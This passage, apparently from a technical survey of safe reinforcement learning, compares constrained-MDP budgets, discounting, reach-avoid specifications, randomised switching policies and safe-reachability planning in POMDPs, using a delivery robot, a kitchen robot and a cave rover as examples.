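An undiscounted budget of d therefore keeps the probability of a violation at or below d. With a budget of 0.05, at most 5% of runs contain an unsafe step. With a budget of 1 or more, the inequality gives no useful bound on the probability of a violation, because no probability exceeds 1.

Benchmarks often set the budget far above 1. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, the customary budget is 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1000. A robot could drive through a hazard in every episode and still satisfy this constraint if it averaged no more than 25 steps there per episode. Good results on such a benchmark show that an algorithm can keep the average number of unsafe steps near a chosen level, but they are little evidence of how often an episode has no unsafe steps at all.

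A small budget, by contrast, can be much stricter than intended. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) trains a humanoid robot that acts 50 times a second in ten-second episodes. Suppose such a robot sometimes falls halfway through an episode and stays down, which makes 250 unsafe steps. A budget of 0.05 expected unsafe steps per episode then allows a fall in at most one episode in 5000, even if the designer only wanted to limit falls to one episode in 20.

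This may explain why the literature describes the cumulative constraint both as stricter and as looser than a limit on the probability of violation. Wachi and colleagues' survey of constraint formulations, which proves the inequality above, treats the expected count as a conservative substitute for the probability, while *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the cumulative constraint more lenient. Which one is stricter depends on the budget. Paternain and colleagues show that a policy with violation probability at most δ also spends at most a fraction δ of its time in unsafe states on average, so limiting that fraction to δ is the looser requirement. If δ is 0.05 and a run has 1000 steps, it allows an average of 50 unsafe steps per run. Limiting the expected total count to δ is stricter than limiting the probability, because it allows an average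 of only 0.05 unsafe steps per run.

Chow and colleagues remove the mismatch by adding one bit to the state, which records whether the run has already been unsafe, so that only the first violation incurs a cost.

### Late violations

Discounting weakens the guarantee further, because a violation at step t counts only γᵗ. Every step up to T has a weight of at least γᵀ, so a discounted budget of d gives

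P(violation by step T) ≤ d/γᵀ

Mestres and colleagues derive this bound in an appendix. With d = 0.03 and γ = 0.9, it limits the probability of a violation within ten steps to 0.086. The limit rises to 0.97 by step 33 and exceeds 1 from step 34, where it no longer restricts the probability. Paternain and colleagues use the same relation in reverse, requiring a discounted count of at most δγᵀ to guarantee safety with probability 1 − δ up to step T. For δ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and T = 1000, the count can be at most about two millionths.

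The robot's detour has a discounted cost of 0.028, so it meets a budget of 0.03, but its true collision risk is 0.048. The discounted cost can be read as the chance that the robot hits someone before the run is called off, if every run had a 10% chance of being called off at each step. Paternain and colleagues show that a discounted sum is equivalent to an ordinary sum over a run of random length like this. In the actual building nobody calls off the run, so the true risk also includes later collisions.

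A policy can even lower its discounted cost by delaying. Suppose that at each step the robot waits with probability 10/11 and otherwise sets off on the detour. It waits ten steps on average, which halves its discounted cost to 0.014. But it is almost certain to set off eventually, so its true risk is still 0.048. With longer delays, the robot could meet any positive budget without becoming safer.

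The delay also halves the discounted reward, so the robot has no reason to wait if the budget allows it to leave at once. Under a budget of 0.014, however, no policy does better than this delay. A robot that tosses a coin at the start and never leaves if it gets tails does equally well in the CMDP, even though it actually halves the collision risk and the deliveries.

These bounds can still be useful when the horizon is short and γ is close to 1. Mestres and colleagues found that some discounting improved training and showed how much to tighten the budget to compensate.

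### The case for a budget

Many costs are quantities that people want to limit on average. Chow and colleagues mention maintenance, where a system can tolerate a certain expected number of visits to a hazardous condition. Wear on a motor and a fleet's electricity bill are similar, and it would be artificial to divide their levels into safe and unsafe. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay within its battery's capacity until it reaches a charger. A limit on the probability of running out would suit this example better, because a car with an empty battery is stranded however much charge other cars have left.

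Costs can also reflect severity. A reach-avoid probability counts a brushed sleeve and a broken leg as the same failure if both are in F, whereas a cost function can assign the broken leg a cost a thousand times higher. Hounie and colleagues make the related objection that constraints that need only hold with high probability allow violations of any size as long as they are rare.

A budget also makes the trade-off between safety and performance measurable, since the multiplier λ is the rate at which expected discounted reward falls as the budget shrinks. In the example, λ is about 4.5 at a budget of 0.03, so raising the budget to 0.04 would add about 0.045 to the expected discounted reward. A manager can use that number to decide whether the extra deliveries are worth the extra risk.

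Algorithms for the expected-cost constraint are also much further developed. Wachi and colleagues list more than twenty methods for it and only four for a limit on the probability of any violation, and several software libraries implement the expected-cost methods. Part of the reason is that a count of violations gives the agent more to learn from than a single pass-or-fail result at the end of the run. Mestres and colleagues cover both kinds of constraint in their theory, but in their robot experiments the probability constraint tended to stall learning, so they trained with a cumulative cost instead.

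Their results also show that a mature method isn't always the best one. On a humanoid squatting task, their algorithm had fewer violations than two standard CMDP methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian. It earned more reward than CPO and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. A fixed penalty with the right weight did about as well as their algorithm, but the right weight depended heavily on the task.

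### Between a budget and a specification

The seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare all maximise expected reward and differ only in the safety constraint. In the robot example, four of them can be placed between the basic CMDP and a guarantee of permanent safety, though the survey orders them by what they constrain. One group limits expected values, either over the whole run or at each step. Another requires the limit to hold with probability 1. The survey shows how to turn a limit on a run's total cost into a limit on each step by tracking the remaining budget.

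The joint chance constraint falls between these groups. It requires the probability of ever entering F to be at most some number ξ. It depends on whether any violation occurs, as a specification does, and not on when. The survey describes it as hard to solve directly, and most work on it relies on approximations or extra assumptions. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies a more general version, in which a run's discounted cost must stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. If d is zero and only unsafe states have a cost, this becomes a limit on the probability of any violation. The discount factor then no longer matters, since a discounted sum of costs is zero only if every cost is zero.

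Zhou and colleagues strengthen the CMDP in another way. Their uniformly constrained MDP limits the expected future cost from every state and action that the policy can reach, so safe start states can't offset dangerous ones. In the example with the side door, the corridor would violate this limit. They still limit an expectation because banning risky states outright would be too cautious for driving. For instance, a ban might stop a car from ever entering a narrow street where it has to negotiate with oncoming traffic.

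Taken literally, though, their constraint can be very strict. If a run continues after a violation, the unsafe state is a reachable state with a cost of 1, so any limit below 1 rules out every policy that could enter it. Their algorithm only approximates the constraint, by weighting the task reward less wherever it predicts danger. It reduced collisions by 33% in a simulated walking task and cut violations by at least half in a driving simulator, with little loss of reward.

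With a safety limit of 0.03 and γ = 0.9, these requirements judge the robot's choices as follows:

| Requirement | Corridor | Wait | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost from the start at most 0.03 | fails | meets | meets (0.028) |
| The same limit from every reachable state and action | fails | meets | fails (0.031 in the passage) |
| Probability of any collision at most 0.03 | fails | meets | fails (0.048) |
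| No collision, with probability 1 | fails | meets | fails |
| G before F with probability at least 0.95 | fails | fails | meets |

The uniform constraint rules out the detour because the robot is one step closer to a possible collision once it is in the passage, so the collision is discounted less. Only the reach-avoid requirement in the last row rules out waiting.

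## When a constrained problem and a safe-reachability problem coincide

Most of the mismatches between the robot's CMDP and its reach-avoid specification came from discounting and counting unsafe steps. A designer can avoid both by using long-run averages. Omidi and colleagues proved that the constrained problem then has exactly the same optimal policies as a reach-avoid problem with a cap on risk. However, the best policy may have to choose at random, once, whether to attempt the task.

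### Averages that equal probabilities

Suppose that G and F are absorbing, as they are in the delivery example. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in G, and it has a constraint value of 1 for every step it spends outside F. Instead of a discounted sum, take the long-run average of each:

g_r = lim (1/N) E[r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_N₋₁)]

as N grows, and likewise g_c for the constraint values. The problem is to make g_r as large as possible while keeping g_c at or above a safety level δ. This is the same as charging a cost of 1 per step in F and limiting the average cost to 1 − δ.

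The proof is short. The expected reward at step k is the probability that the robot is in G at that step. Since the robot never leaves G, this is also the probability that it has entered G by step k, and as k grows it rises towards the probability that the robot ever enters G. When a sequence approaches a limit, the average of its first N terms approaches the same limit, so g_r is the probability of ever entering G. A run that enters F stays there, so any run that enters G must have got there first:

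g_r = P(T_G < T_F)

By the same reasoning, the average share of time spent in F is the probability of ever entering F, which gives

g_c = 1 − P(T_F < ∞)

Both equations hold for every policy, including history-dependent ones, so the two problems have the same feasible policies and the same optimal policies.

In the example, the detour earns an average reward of 0.90 over the first 100 steps, 0.947 over the first 1000, and 0.952 in the limit. The corridor earns 0.891, 0.899 and 0.900. With γ = 0.9, the corridor looked better because the robot arrived sooner, but a few steps' delay makes no difference to a long-run average.

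### Runs that continue after a collision

Ávila and Junca (2018) proposed using long-run averages in *On reachability of Markov chains*. They note that earlier work used undiscounted totals, assuming that every policy eventually enters G or F. The robot's "wait" action violates that assumption, but the long-run average formulation doesn't require it.

Ávila and Junca also study a version in which F is not absorbing, so a run continues after entering it. The policy maximises the probability of ever reaching G, subject to a cap on the probability of ever entering F. A robot that hits someone and then docks therefore counts as a success. Because the best policy depends on whether the run has already entered F, Ávila and Junca add one bit to the state to record this, much as Chow and colleagues did to count only the first violation.

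This version has an unpleasant side effect. After the first collision, further collisions cost nothing. Ávila and Junca simulated an object drifting across a windy grid with obstacles, and after hitting one obstacle it made no effort to avoid the others. That would be a terrible specification for a robot among people. Making F absorbing removes the incentive, because a run that has entered F can no longer succeed. (In the real building, someone still has to make sure that the robot stops.)

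### The linear program

If the transition probabilities are known, a linear program finds the best averages. The discounted version had one variable for each state and action, but Omidi and colleagues need two. One, z(s,a), is the long-run fraction of time the robot spends in state s taking action a. The other, y(s,a), is a transient flow, which tracks how probability moves from the start state through the model before it settles.

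The program maximises the total of z over G. For every state s′ it requires

Σₐ z(s′,a) = Σ z(s,a) p(s′|s,a)

Σₐ z(s′,a) + Σₐ y(s′,a) = μ(s′) + Σ y(s,a) p(s′|s,a)

where μ is the distribution of start states, as before. The total of z outside F must be at least δ, and no variable may be negative. The first equation makes the long-run behaviour self-sustaining, since the robot must enter each state as often as it leaves. According to the second, all the probability that starts in a state or flows into it must either settle there or flow on.

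Suppose the designer caps the robot's collision risk at 0.03, so that δ = 0.97. The optimal solution is then:

| State and action | Transient flow y | Long-run frequency z |
|---|---|---|
| Mailroom door, wait | 0 | 0.37 |
| Mailroom door, detour | 0.63 | 0 |
| Passage, keep going | 3.00 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0.60 |
| F | 0 | 0.03 |

A probability of 0.37 stays at the door permanently, and the other 0.63 moves into the passage. At each step, 79% of the flow in the passage stays there, so the total flow through it is 0.63/0.21 = 3. A fifth of that, 0.60, ends in G, and a hundredth, 0.03, ends in F. The corridor is not used because it yields only nine deliveries per collision, compared with twenty for the detour.

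### Why the robot has to toss a coin

No stationary policy can produce these frequencies. As under the earlier budget of 0.02, a robot that makes a new random choice at every step will eventually set off, and its collision risk will be 0.048. Taking the corridor some of the time only raises the risk. The only stationary policy within the cap is to wait forever, so the robot delivers nothing.

A single random choice at the first step solves the problem. The robot takes the detour with probability 0.63 and otherwise stays at the door permanently. The risk is 0.63 × 0.048 = 0.03, and the reach-avoid probability is 0.63 × 0.952 = 0.60. The robot doesn't have to remember the outcome of the choice, only that the first step is over, because if it is still at the door after that step, the outcome must have been to stay.

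This difficulty does not arise in the discounted CMDP, where a robot that kept delaying its departure did as well as one that tossed a coin. In a long-run average, by contrast, delay has no effect on risk. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) explains more generally that, with a discount factor, there is usually a stationary policy with the same expected frequencies as any given policy.

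Omidi and colleagues prove that the gap in the probability of reaching G between the best stationary policy and the best policy overall can be arbitrarily close to 1. In their example, the system can stay where it is or try to leave. Each attempt fails with probability 0.9, and if the system leaves, it enters F with probability β and G otherwise. Any stationary policy that ever tries to leave therefore enters F with total probability β. They cap this probability just below β, at β(1 − β), so a stationary policy has to stay put and never reaches G. A policy that decides once, at the start, whether to leave, and does so with probability 1 − β, meets the cap exactly and reaches G with probability (1 − β)², which is about 0.98 when β = 0.01.

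The gap is this large only because the cap is just below the risk of leaving. With β = 0.01 the cap is 0.0099, and raising it by 0.0001 would let a stationary policy reach G with probability 0.99. A designer who saw this would probably ask whether the cap needed to be so exact. But the problem also occurs when the cap is well below the risk, as in the delivery robot example, where the cap is 0.03 and the detour's risk is 0.048.

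### Reading a policy from the solution

To construct an optimal policy in general, Omidi and colleagues use a method that Krass and Vrieze published in 2002. It combines two stationary policies. The system starts with a travelling policy, which chooses actions in proportion to y, and at some point switches permanently to a settling policy, which chooses them in proportion to z. In each state it visits before the switch, it switches with probability

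z(s) / (z(s) + y(s))

where z(s) and y(s) are totals over the actions in s. At the mailroom door this probability is 0.37, and the settling policy there is to wait. If the robot doesn't switch, it takes the detour. In the passage z is zero, so the robot can't switch there. The general method therefore produces exactly the coin toss above.

Omidi and colleagues call the result a lottery policy. It needs one extra bit to record whether the switch has happened, and it is stationary if the state includes that bit. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020), which also describes the method of Krass and Vrieze, instead looks for a stationary policy in the original MDP whenever one satisfies the requirements. In the robot example, that policy would be to wait.

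Ávila and Junca had already derived the same linear program from a Lagrangian penalty, but they built a stationary policy from its solution. In states where z is positive, their policy follows z and ignores y. At the mailroom door, it therefore waits with probability 1 and achieves 0, although the program's optimal value is 0.60. Their optimality proof assumes that the policy reproduces the frequencies in the solution, which is true without a constraint but can fail with one. Their extra bit doesn't help, because it records past visits to F and the waiting robot has never visited F. However, Omidi and colleagues show that this stationary policy is optimal, and no coin is necessary, when the safety constraint has slack at the optimum.

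The need for memory was already known for long-run averages in general. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, proved that one random switch between two modes is enough to achieve any achievable combination of expected averages. In their example, the agent can stay in a state and collect one reward forever, or leave and collect another forever. Tossing a coin once to choose gives an expected average of 0.5 for each reward, but any stationary policy gives 1 for one and 0 for the other. They too corrected an earlier paper, which had claimed that stationary policies could come arbitrarily close to the best trade-offs.

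### When stationary policies are enough

This kind of coin toss is necessary only because the robot can satisfy its safety constraint by doing nothing. If every requirement is to reach something, waiting forever does not help. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) showed that randomised stationary policies suffice for several reachability objectives at once.

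Xuan and Wang reach a similar conclusion for a problem that looks much like that of Omidi and colleagues. They maximise the probability of one event while requiring another to happen with at least a given probability, and a run can complete either event in finite time. In one example, the agent wants to visit a first target as often as possible but must visit a second target with probability 0.9. Half of all runs start where the agent can visit both targets if it visits the second before the first. The other half start where it must choose between them. The best policy visits the first target in 60% of runs.

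This policy has to remember whether the agent has already visited the second target. Once the state includes that fact, a stationary policy is enough. The proof shows that waiting can't help, because a run that stays forever among states from which it could still reach a target contributes nothing to either probability. Sending that run towards a target can only raise the probabilities. The same change would be a mistake for the robot at the mailroom door, because a run that waits there forever counts towards safety.

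### What the switch gains in practice

Omidi and colleagues tested their method on a six-state problem with one goal state, one unsafe state and a required safety level of 0.85. The linear program's solution gives three policies to compare:

| Policy | Reach-avoid probability | Probability of never entering F |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling policy alone | 0.591 | 0.813 |
| Settling policy alone | 0.383 | 0.957 |
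| Switching from the first to the second | 0.537 | 0.850 |

The travelling policy is not safe enough. The settling policy is the stationary policy that Ávila and Junca's construction would give. It satisfies the constraint but leaves much of the permitted risk unused, while the switching policy uses all of the permitted risk. The comparison may somewhat overstate the switching policy's advantage, because 0.383 is the value of this one stationary policy and another stationary policy might do better.

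A larger test uses Zermelo's navigation problem, in which a ship has to reach a port on a windy river without hitting the banks or an island. It can also anchor permanently in a patch of shallow water, where it is safe but will never arrive. The switching policy produced these outcomes:

| Required safety level | Reaches port | Anchors forever | Hits the island or leaves the river |
|---|---|---|---|
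| 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

At a safety level of 0.95, the ship reaches port only about once in twelve voyages. Accepting another 10 percentage points of risk adds 32 points to its chance of arrival, but a further 18 points of risk adds only 27. At a safety level of 0.65, the constraint has no effect because the policy most likely to reach port is already safer than required.

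The switching policy's advantage over the stationary policy was much smaller here than the theorem allows. Across twelve safety levels, it raised the probability of reaching port by at most 16%, from 0.138 to 0.160 at a safety level of 0.9322. At three of the levels it made no difference. In a large problem, a stationary policy often has many ways to trade a little safety for a little progress, which probably explains why it loses less here than in the delivery robot problem, where the only real choice is whether to go.

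The third experiment concerns only safety. A motor has to keep a pendulum within 0.3 radians of upright, and within a speed limit, despite random disturbances. At the edge of the permitted range, holding the pendulum against gravity takes nearly all of the motor's torque. Because there is no goal to reach, a single stationary policy is the safest from every start state, so the controller doesn't need to choose among policies at random.

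Omidi and colleagues computed the set of states from which the pendulum can stay within its limits forever with probability 1, and compared it with the set produced by an existing method that uses discounting. At the heaviest discounting they tried, equivalent to γ ≈ 0.97 per step, the discounted method clearly included states from which every policy has some chance of failure. The error shrank with less discounting and was smallest with none (γ = 1), but the method is guaranteed to converge only when γ is below 1.

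The ship and the pendulum move continuously, so Omidi and colleagues had to approximate them on a grid, estimating each transition from 100 random samples. A disturbance with a probability of one in a thousand will usually be missing from such a sample, although it could cause an accident. The guarantees apply to the grid model and do not automatically carry over to the original system.

### After the coin has landed

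One objection to the robot's coin toss is that the collision risk is within the cap of 0.03 only before the toss. Once the coin has landed on the detour, the remaining risk is 0.048, and the fact that the robot might have stayed at the door does not make a person in the passage any safer.

The runs that stay at home offset the runs that set off, much as safe runs from the side door offset dangerous ones through the corridor. Safer start states can also still offset more dangerous ones, because the linear program has a solution whenever the highest achievable safety, averaged over start states, is at least δ, even if some start states can't meet δ on their own.

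Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the cap. If a building manager wants to limit collisions to an average of 300 in 10,000 runs, the coin flip meets that limit and the robot delivers about 6000 parcels. Sending only the 6300 most urgent parcels would be better still. But if the cap is meant to protect whoever is near the robot, the coin flip doesn't help, because everyone the robot meets faces the full risk of the detour.

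The coin-toss plan is also inconsistent over time. Suppose the robot stays after the toss, then replans from the door with the same cap of 0.03. The best plan is again to toss a coin. A robot that replans at every step will eventually set off, and its overall risk will be 0.048, even though each plan satisfied the cap when the robot made it.

Bellman's principle of optimality requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the plan reaches. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that a constraint on expected frequencies can make the only optimal policy violate this principle. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023) restates the counterexample as a reach-avoid problem with a risk cap of 0.125. From state i, half of all runs have a risk of 0.2 whatever the agent does. The other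 half go to state j, where the agent can choose a careful action with a cost of 20 and a risk of 0.05, or a riskier one with a cost of 10 and a risk of 0.10.

If the agent starts at j, the cheap action is within the cap and therefore optimal. If it starts at i, taking the cheap action at j gives a total risk of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15, which is too high, while the careful action gives exactly 0.125. The right choice at j therefore depends on where the run began, even though what happened at i has no effect on what happens after j.

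*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) accepts this and changes the constraint as the plan proceeds. Arriving at a state is different from starting there, so the rest of the plan only has to be optimal for the remaining allowance. In the delivery example, a robot that has tossed "stay" has an allowance of zero, so it never tosses again. One that has tossed "detour" has an allowance of 0.048. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) also resolves Haviv's example, using a "risk-to-go" that keeps later decisions consistent with earlier ones.

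Misra and colleagues reject the first solution because they think a safety guarantee should not depend on what has already happened, and the second because they think it takes too much computation. They apply the same cap at every state, with a separate penalty weight for each, and treat the problem as a game between the policy and the weights. Their algorithm chooses the riskier action at j for runs from either state, and they conclude that Bellman's principle holds again. But by their own figures, this choice gives a risk of 0.15 from i, which violates the cap. Their calculation for i leaves out the risk after j. A policy that met the cap from both states would have to use the careful action at j, even in runs that start there, for which the riskier action would be safe enough.

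Haviv also found that the conflict disappears if the constraint applies to each run rather than to the average over runs. This makes the constraint much stricter for a reach-avoid task. Because F is absorbing, a run either stays out of F forever or enters it and never leaves, so its long-run share of time outside F is either 1 or 0. Requiring a share of at least 0.97 on every run therefore rules out any chance of a collision, and the delivery robot has to stay at the mailroom door.

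## Partial observability: requiring safety after every observation

So far the delivery robot has always known its state, but real robots have to infer theirs from cameras and other sensors. A camera can miss a person behind a half-open door. The coin-toss problem therefore recurs after every reading. A policy may be safe enough on average before the run starts but look too dangerous once the robot has made a new observation.

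### Beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent doesn't see the state. After each action it receives an observation instead, and Z(o|s′,a) is the probability of observation o if action a has led to state s′. The agent keeps a belief b, where b(s) is the probability that the state is s, given everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

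b′(s′) = Z(o|s′,a) Σ p(s′|s,a) b(s) / P(o|b,a)

The sum runs over the possible current states s. Dividing by P(o|b,a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the probabilities in the new belief add up to 1. A belief contains everything from the past that matters for the future, so we can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. But there are infinitely many beliefs, even with only three states.

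Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, defined the safe-reachability objective for this setting, using two sets of beliefs:

- A goal belief gives G a probability above 1 − δ₁.
- A safe belief gives F a probability below δ₂.

A policy is valid if, whatever observations the robot receives, it eventually reaches a goal belief and has only safe beliefs before then. Doing well on average over the observations isn't enough.

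### Which hand should pick up the cup?

In Wang and colleagues' example, a kitchen robot has to take a cup from a storage area. With its left hand, it gets the cup with probability 0.90 and hits the storage with probability 0.10. With its right hand, it gets the cup with probability 0.85, hits the storage with probability 0.10, and otherwise remains where it was. The objective requires the probability of holding the cup to be above 0.8 and the probability of a collision to be below 0.2.

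After the attempt, a sensor reports whether there is a cup in the hand. The sensor's error rates appear in a thesis by Wang, *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability and Quantitative Objectives*. For the left hand, the sensor reports a cup with probability 0.8 if the robot has one and 0.3 if it has collided. For the right hand, it reports a cup with probability 0.8 whatever has happened, so the reading is worthless. In 1000 attempts with each hand, the average results are:

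| Hand and reading | Attempts | Cup in hand | Collision | Neither | Belief meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, "cup" | 750 | 720 | 30 | 0 | yes |
| Left, "no cup" | 250 | 180 | 70 | 0 | no |
| Right, "cup" | 800 | 680 | 80 | 40 | yes |
| Right, "no cup" | 200 | 170 | 20 | 10 | yes |

An agent that maximises reward uses the left hand, however large the penalty for collisions, because both hands have the same collision risk and the left one gets more cups. An expected-cost budget of 0.2 leads to the same choice. But if the left hand's sensor reads "no cup", the robot's belief gives a collision probability of 0.28 and a success probability of 0.72, which breaks both limits, so only the right hand is valid.

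Wang and colleagues conclude that their formulation can better guarantee both safety and reachability. That seems doubtful here, since the right hand causes as many collisions as the left and picks up 50 fewer cups.

The paper doesn't discuss what would happen without the left hand's sensor, but we can work it out from the numbers given. The robot's belief after the attempt would be 0.90 for success and 0.10 for a collision, so the left hand would be valid. Installing the sensor makes the plan invalid, even though it causes no extra collisions. The sensor only separates the 750 attempts that probably went well from the 250 doubtful ones, which should help whoever has to check for damage.

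The right hand passes only because its sensor provides no information. Suppose it had the left hand's sensor, and that this sensor gave the same readings, with the same probabilities, when nothing happened as it did after a collision. After a "no cup" reading, the belief would be about 0.25 for a collision and 0.62 for success, so neither hand would be valid.

With a perfect sensor, the robot knows for certain when it has collided, so a valid policy must succeed on every run, whatever the thresholds. The delivery robot sees its own state, so it can't meet the objective by either route, even with limits as loose as 0.8 and 0.2. If it drove down the corridor without observing its state, its belief would be 0.90 for G and 0.10 for F, and the policy would be valid. A planner with this objective can therefore benefit from avoiding observations after it takes a risk.

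The requirement implies the ordinary one if G and F are absorbing. If every sequence of observations ends in a belief that assigns G a probability above 0.8, then the average of these probabilities over the sequences, which is the reach-avoid probability, is also above 0.8. The left hand is a counterexample to the converse.

If F is not absorbing, the requirement can also be too weak. A follow-up paper, *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs With Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Newaz and colleagues, 2021), points out that the safety limit applies to each step separately, not to the plan as a whole. For example, a robot that can bump into a chair and carry on might have an independent 5% chance of a bump at each of ten steps. It would never exceed a limit of 10%, but its chance of at least one bump would be about 40%. The extra bit that Chow and colleagues add to the state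 would solve this problem.

### Bad news before and after the risk

A limit that applies after every observation makes more sense when the danger still lies ahead. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) describe a rover that must drive through one of two cave tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks incurs a cost of 10 for wheel damage. The expected cost may not exceed 5. Before entering, the rover gets a reading of tunnel A's terrain that is right 80% of the time.

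The expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8 after a "rocky" reading and falls to 2 after a "clear" one. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of 5 and stays within the budget. But in half of all runs, it enters tunnel A when wheel damage is expected, even though tunnel B has no rocks. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

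Replanning also causes problems here, as it did with the coin toss. In a simplified version of the problem, always taking tunnel A earns 12 on average, and committing to tunnel B from the start earns 10. A rover that sets out for tunnel A but replans after the reading switches to tunnel B if the reading is bad, and ends up with less than 10.

Ho and colleagues therefore require, after every history h of t steps, that

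W(h) + γᵗ V(b) ≤ d

where W(h) is the expected discounted cost of the steps already taken, V(b) is the expected future cost from the current belief, and d is the original budget. After a "rocky" reading, this forces the rover into tunnel B. They prove that some optimal policy is always deterministic, so the rover never has to toss a coin.

This rule would also accept the left hand in the cup example, at least if the cost of a pick-up is its 0.10 chance of a collision. W(h) uses the belief the robot had when it took each step, and later readings don't revise it, so a "no cup" reading after the pick-up can't push the cost above a limit of 0.2. It seems right to treat the two cases differently, because the rover can still respond to bad news by choosing the other tunnel, while the kitchen robot can't undo a collision.

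The stricter requirement can still be reasonable after the fact if someone relies on the robot's belief. For example, a robot that hands out medicine should be confident each time that it is holding the right box, whatever it has observed, and it can ask for help if it is unsure.

Limits on future cost are useful even when the agent sees the state. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) limits the expected discounted future cost after every history that can occur, with a separate limit for each state. In its example, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and both lead to state 3. One action there has reward 1 and cost 1, and the other has reward 0 and cost 0. The limit is 0 from state 1 and 1 from the other two states. A stationary policy can never take the rewarding action, because it would also take it in runs from state 1. A policy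 that remembers the starting state can take it in runs from state 2.

Memory also makes the problem easier to solve. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, but their algorithm computes a nearly optimal history-dependent policy in polynomial time, with only small violations of the limits. The algorithm computes which pairs of expected reward and expected cost are achievable from each state. During a run, the agent stores only its current target pair and updates it after every step.

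### Finding a valid policy

A policy for a POMDP is a tree, since the robot may have to act differently after each possible observation. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues call bounded policy synthesis builds this tree from single paths:

1. It writes down the requirements for a path of at most k steps. The path must start at the initial belief, each belief must follow from the last by Bayes' rule, and the path must reach a goal belief through safe beliefs only.
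2. A constraint solver, which is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, proposes such a path. It chooses the observations as well as the actions, so the path may depend on good luck.
3. The algorithm goes back through the path from its last step and considers every other observation the robot could have received. For each one, it computes the resulting belief and calls itself to look for a valid policy from there.
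4. If there is none, it blocks every path that begins with the same actions and observations up to the failed action, and asks the solver for another path.
5. When the solver runs out of paths, the algorithm increases k by one and removes the blocks, because a few extra steps might rescue a plan that failed before. It gives up when k exceeds a fixed horizon h.

In the cup example, the solver might first propose the left hand with the reading "cup". The algorithm then checks "no cup", finds that the belief is no longer safe, and blocks the left hand. The solver then proposes the right hand, which passes the check for both readings.

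The horizon is necessary because no algorithm can tell, for every POMDP, whether the best probability of reaching a target is above 2/3 or below 1/3 (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*). In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can compute this probability in polynomial time. Limiting the number of steps in a plan makes the POMDP problem PSPACE-complete, so it is solvable but probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

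Other objectives are easier. An algorithm can approximate the best discounted reward in any POMDP, because rewards in the distant future contribute little to the total. It can also approximate the best probability of staying safe, so the difficulty comes from the requirement to reach the goal. The problem is also solvable if the policy must reach the goal with probability 1, though Chatterjee and colleagues describe this version as EXPTIME-complete, which means it takes exponential time in the worst case.

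Fijalkow and colleagues also found a class of POMDPs in which an algorithm can approximate, to any desired accuracy, the best probability of reaching a target. In this class, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so an agent that knows its state never loses track of it. The rover's cave should qualify if the rover moves reliably, because the rocks don't move. The cup example doesn't, because the same reading can follow either a success or a collision. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) considers another class, in which the agent is sure to learn its exact state eventually, and proves that certain questions about reaching beliefs can be solved in exponential time for that class.

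Wang and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated kitchen with 24 cells and a horizon of 20 steps. The robot had to cross an area with obstacles in unknown places and then pick up a cup. It could move or look in four directions, but its movements and sensors were unreliable. The researchers estimated that there were at least about 10²¹ possible plans, of which the algorithm checked only about 120 in the largest test.

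That comparison is with trying every plan, so it is little evidence of how the method would perform against a rival planner. The computing time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles. The solver avoids trying most combinations of actions, but the finished policy must cover every combination of observations, and more obstacles require more observations.

### Covering only the likely observations

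Leaving unlikely branches out of the tree can save time. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2020) introduced this approach in a shorter paper, also titled *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*. The robot starts with a plan that covers only a sample of the possible observations, and replans if it receives an observation the plan doesn't cover. The probability that a plan fails is at most the probability that the robot has to replan, so the user can limit the probability of failure by limiting the probability of replanning.

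The 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues adds a memory of earlier results and tests the method in a kitchen with 36 regions. The original algorithm handled four obstacles within half an hour. With a replanning limit of 0.1, the new algorithm was about five times as fast on four obstacles and also handled five. With a limit of 0.9 it handled seven, but the theorem then guarantees success in only one run in ten. The algorithm also checks that every observation it leaves out leads to a safe belief, so the robot is still within its safety limit when replanning fails.

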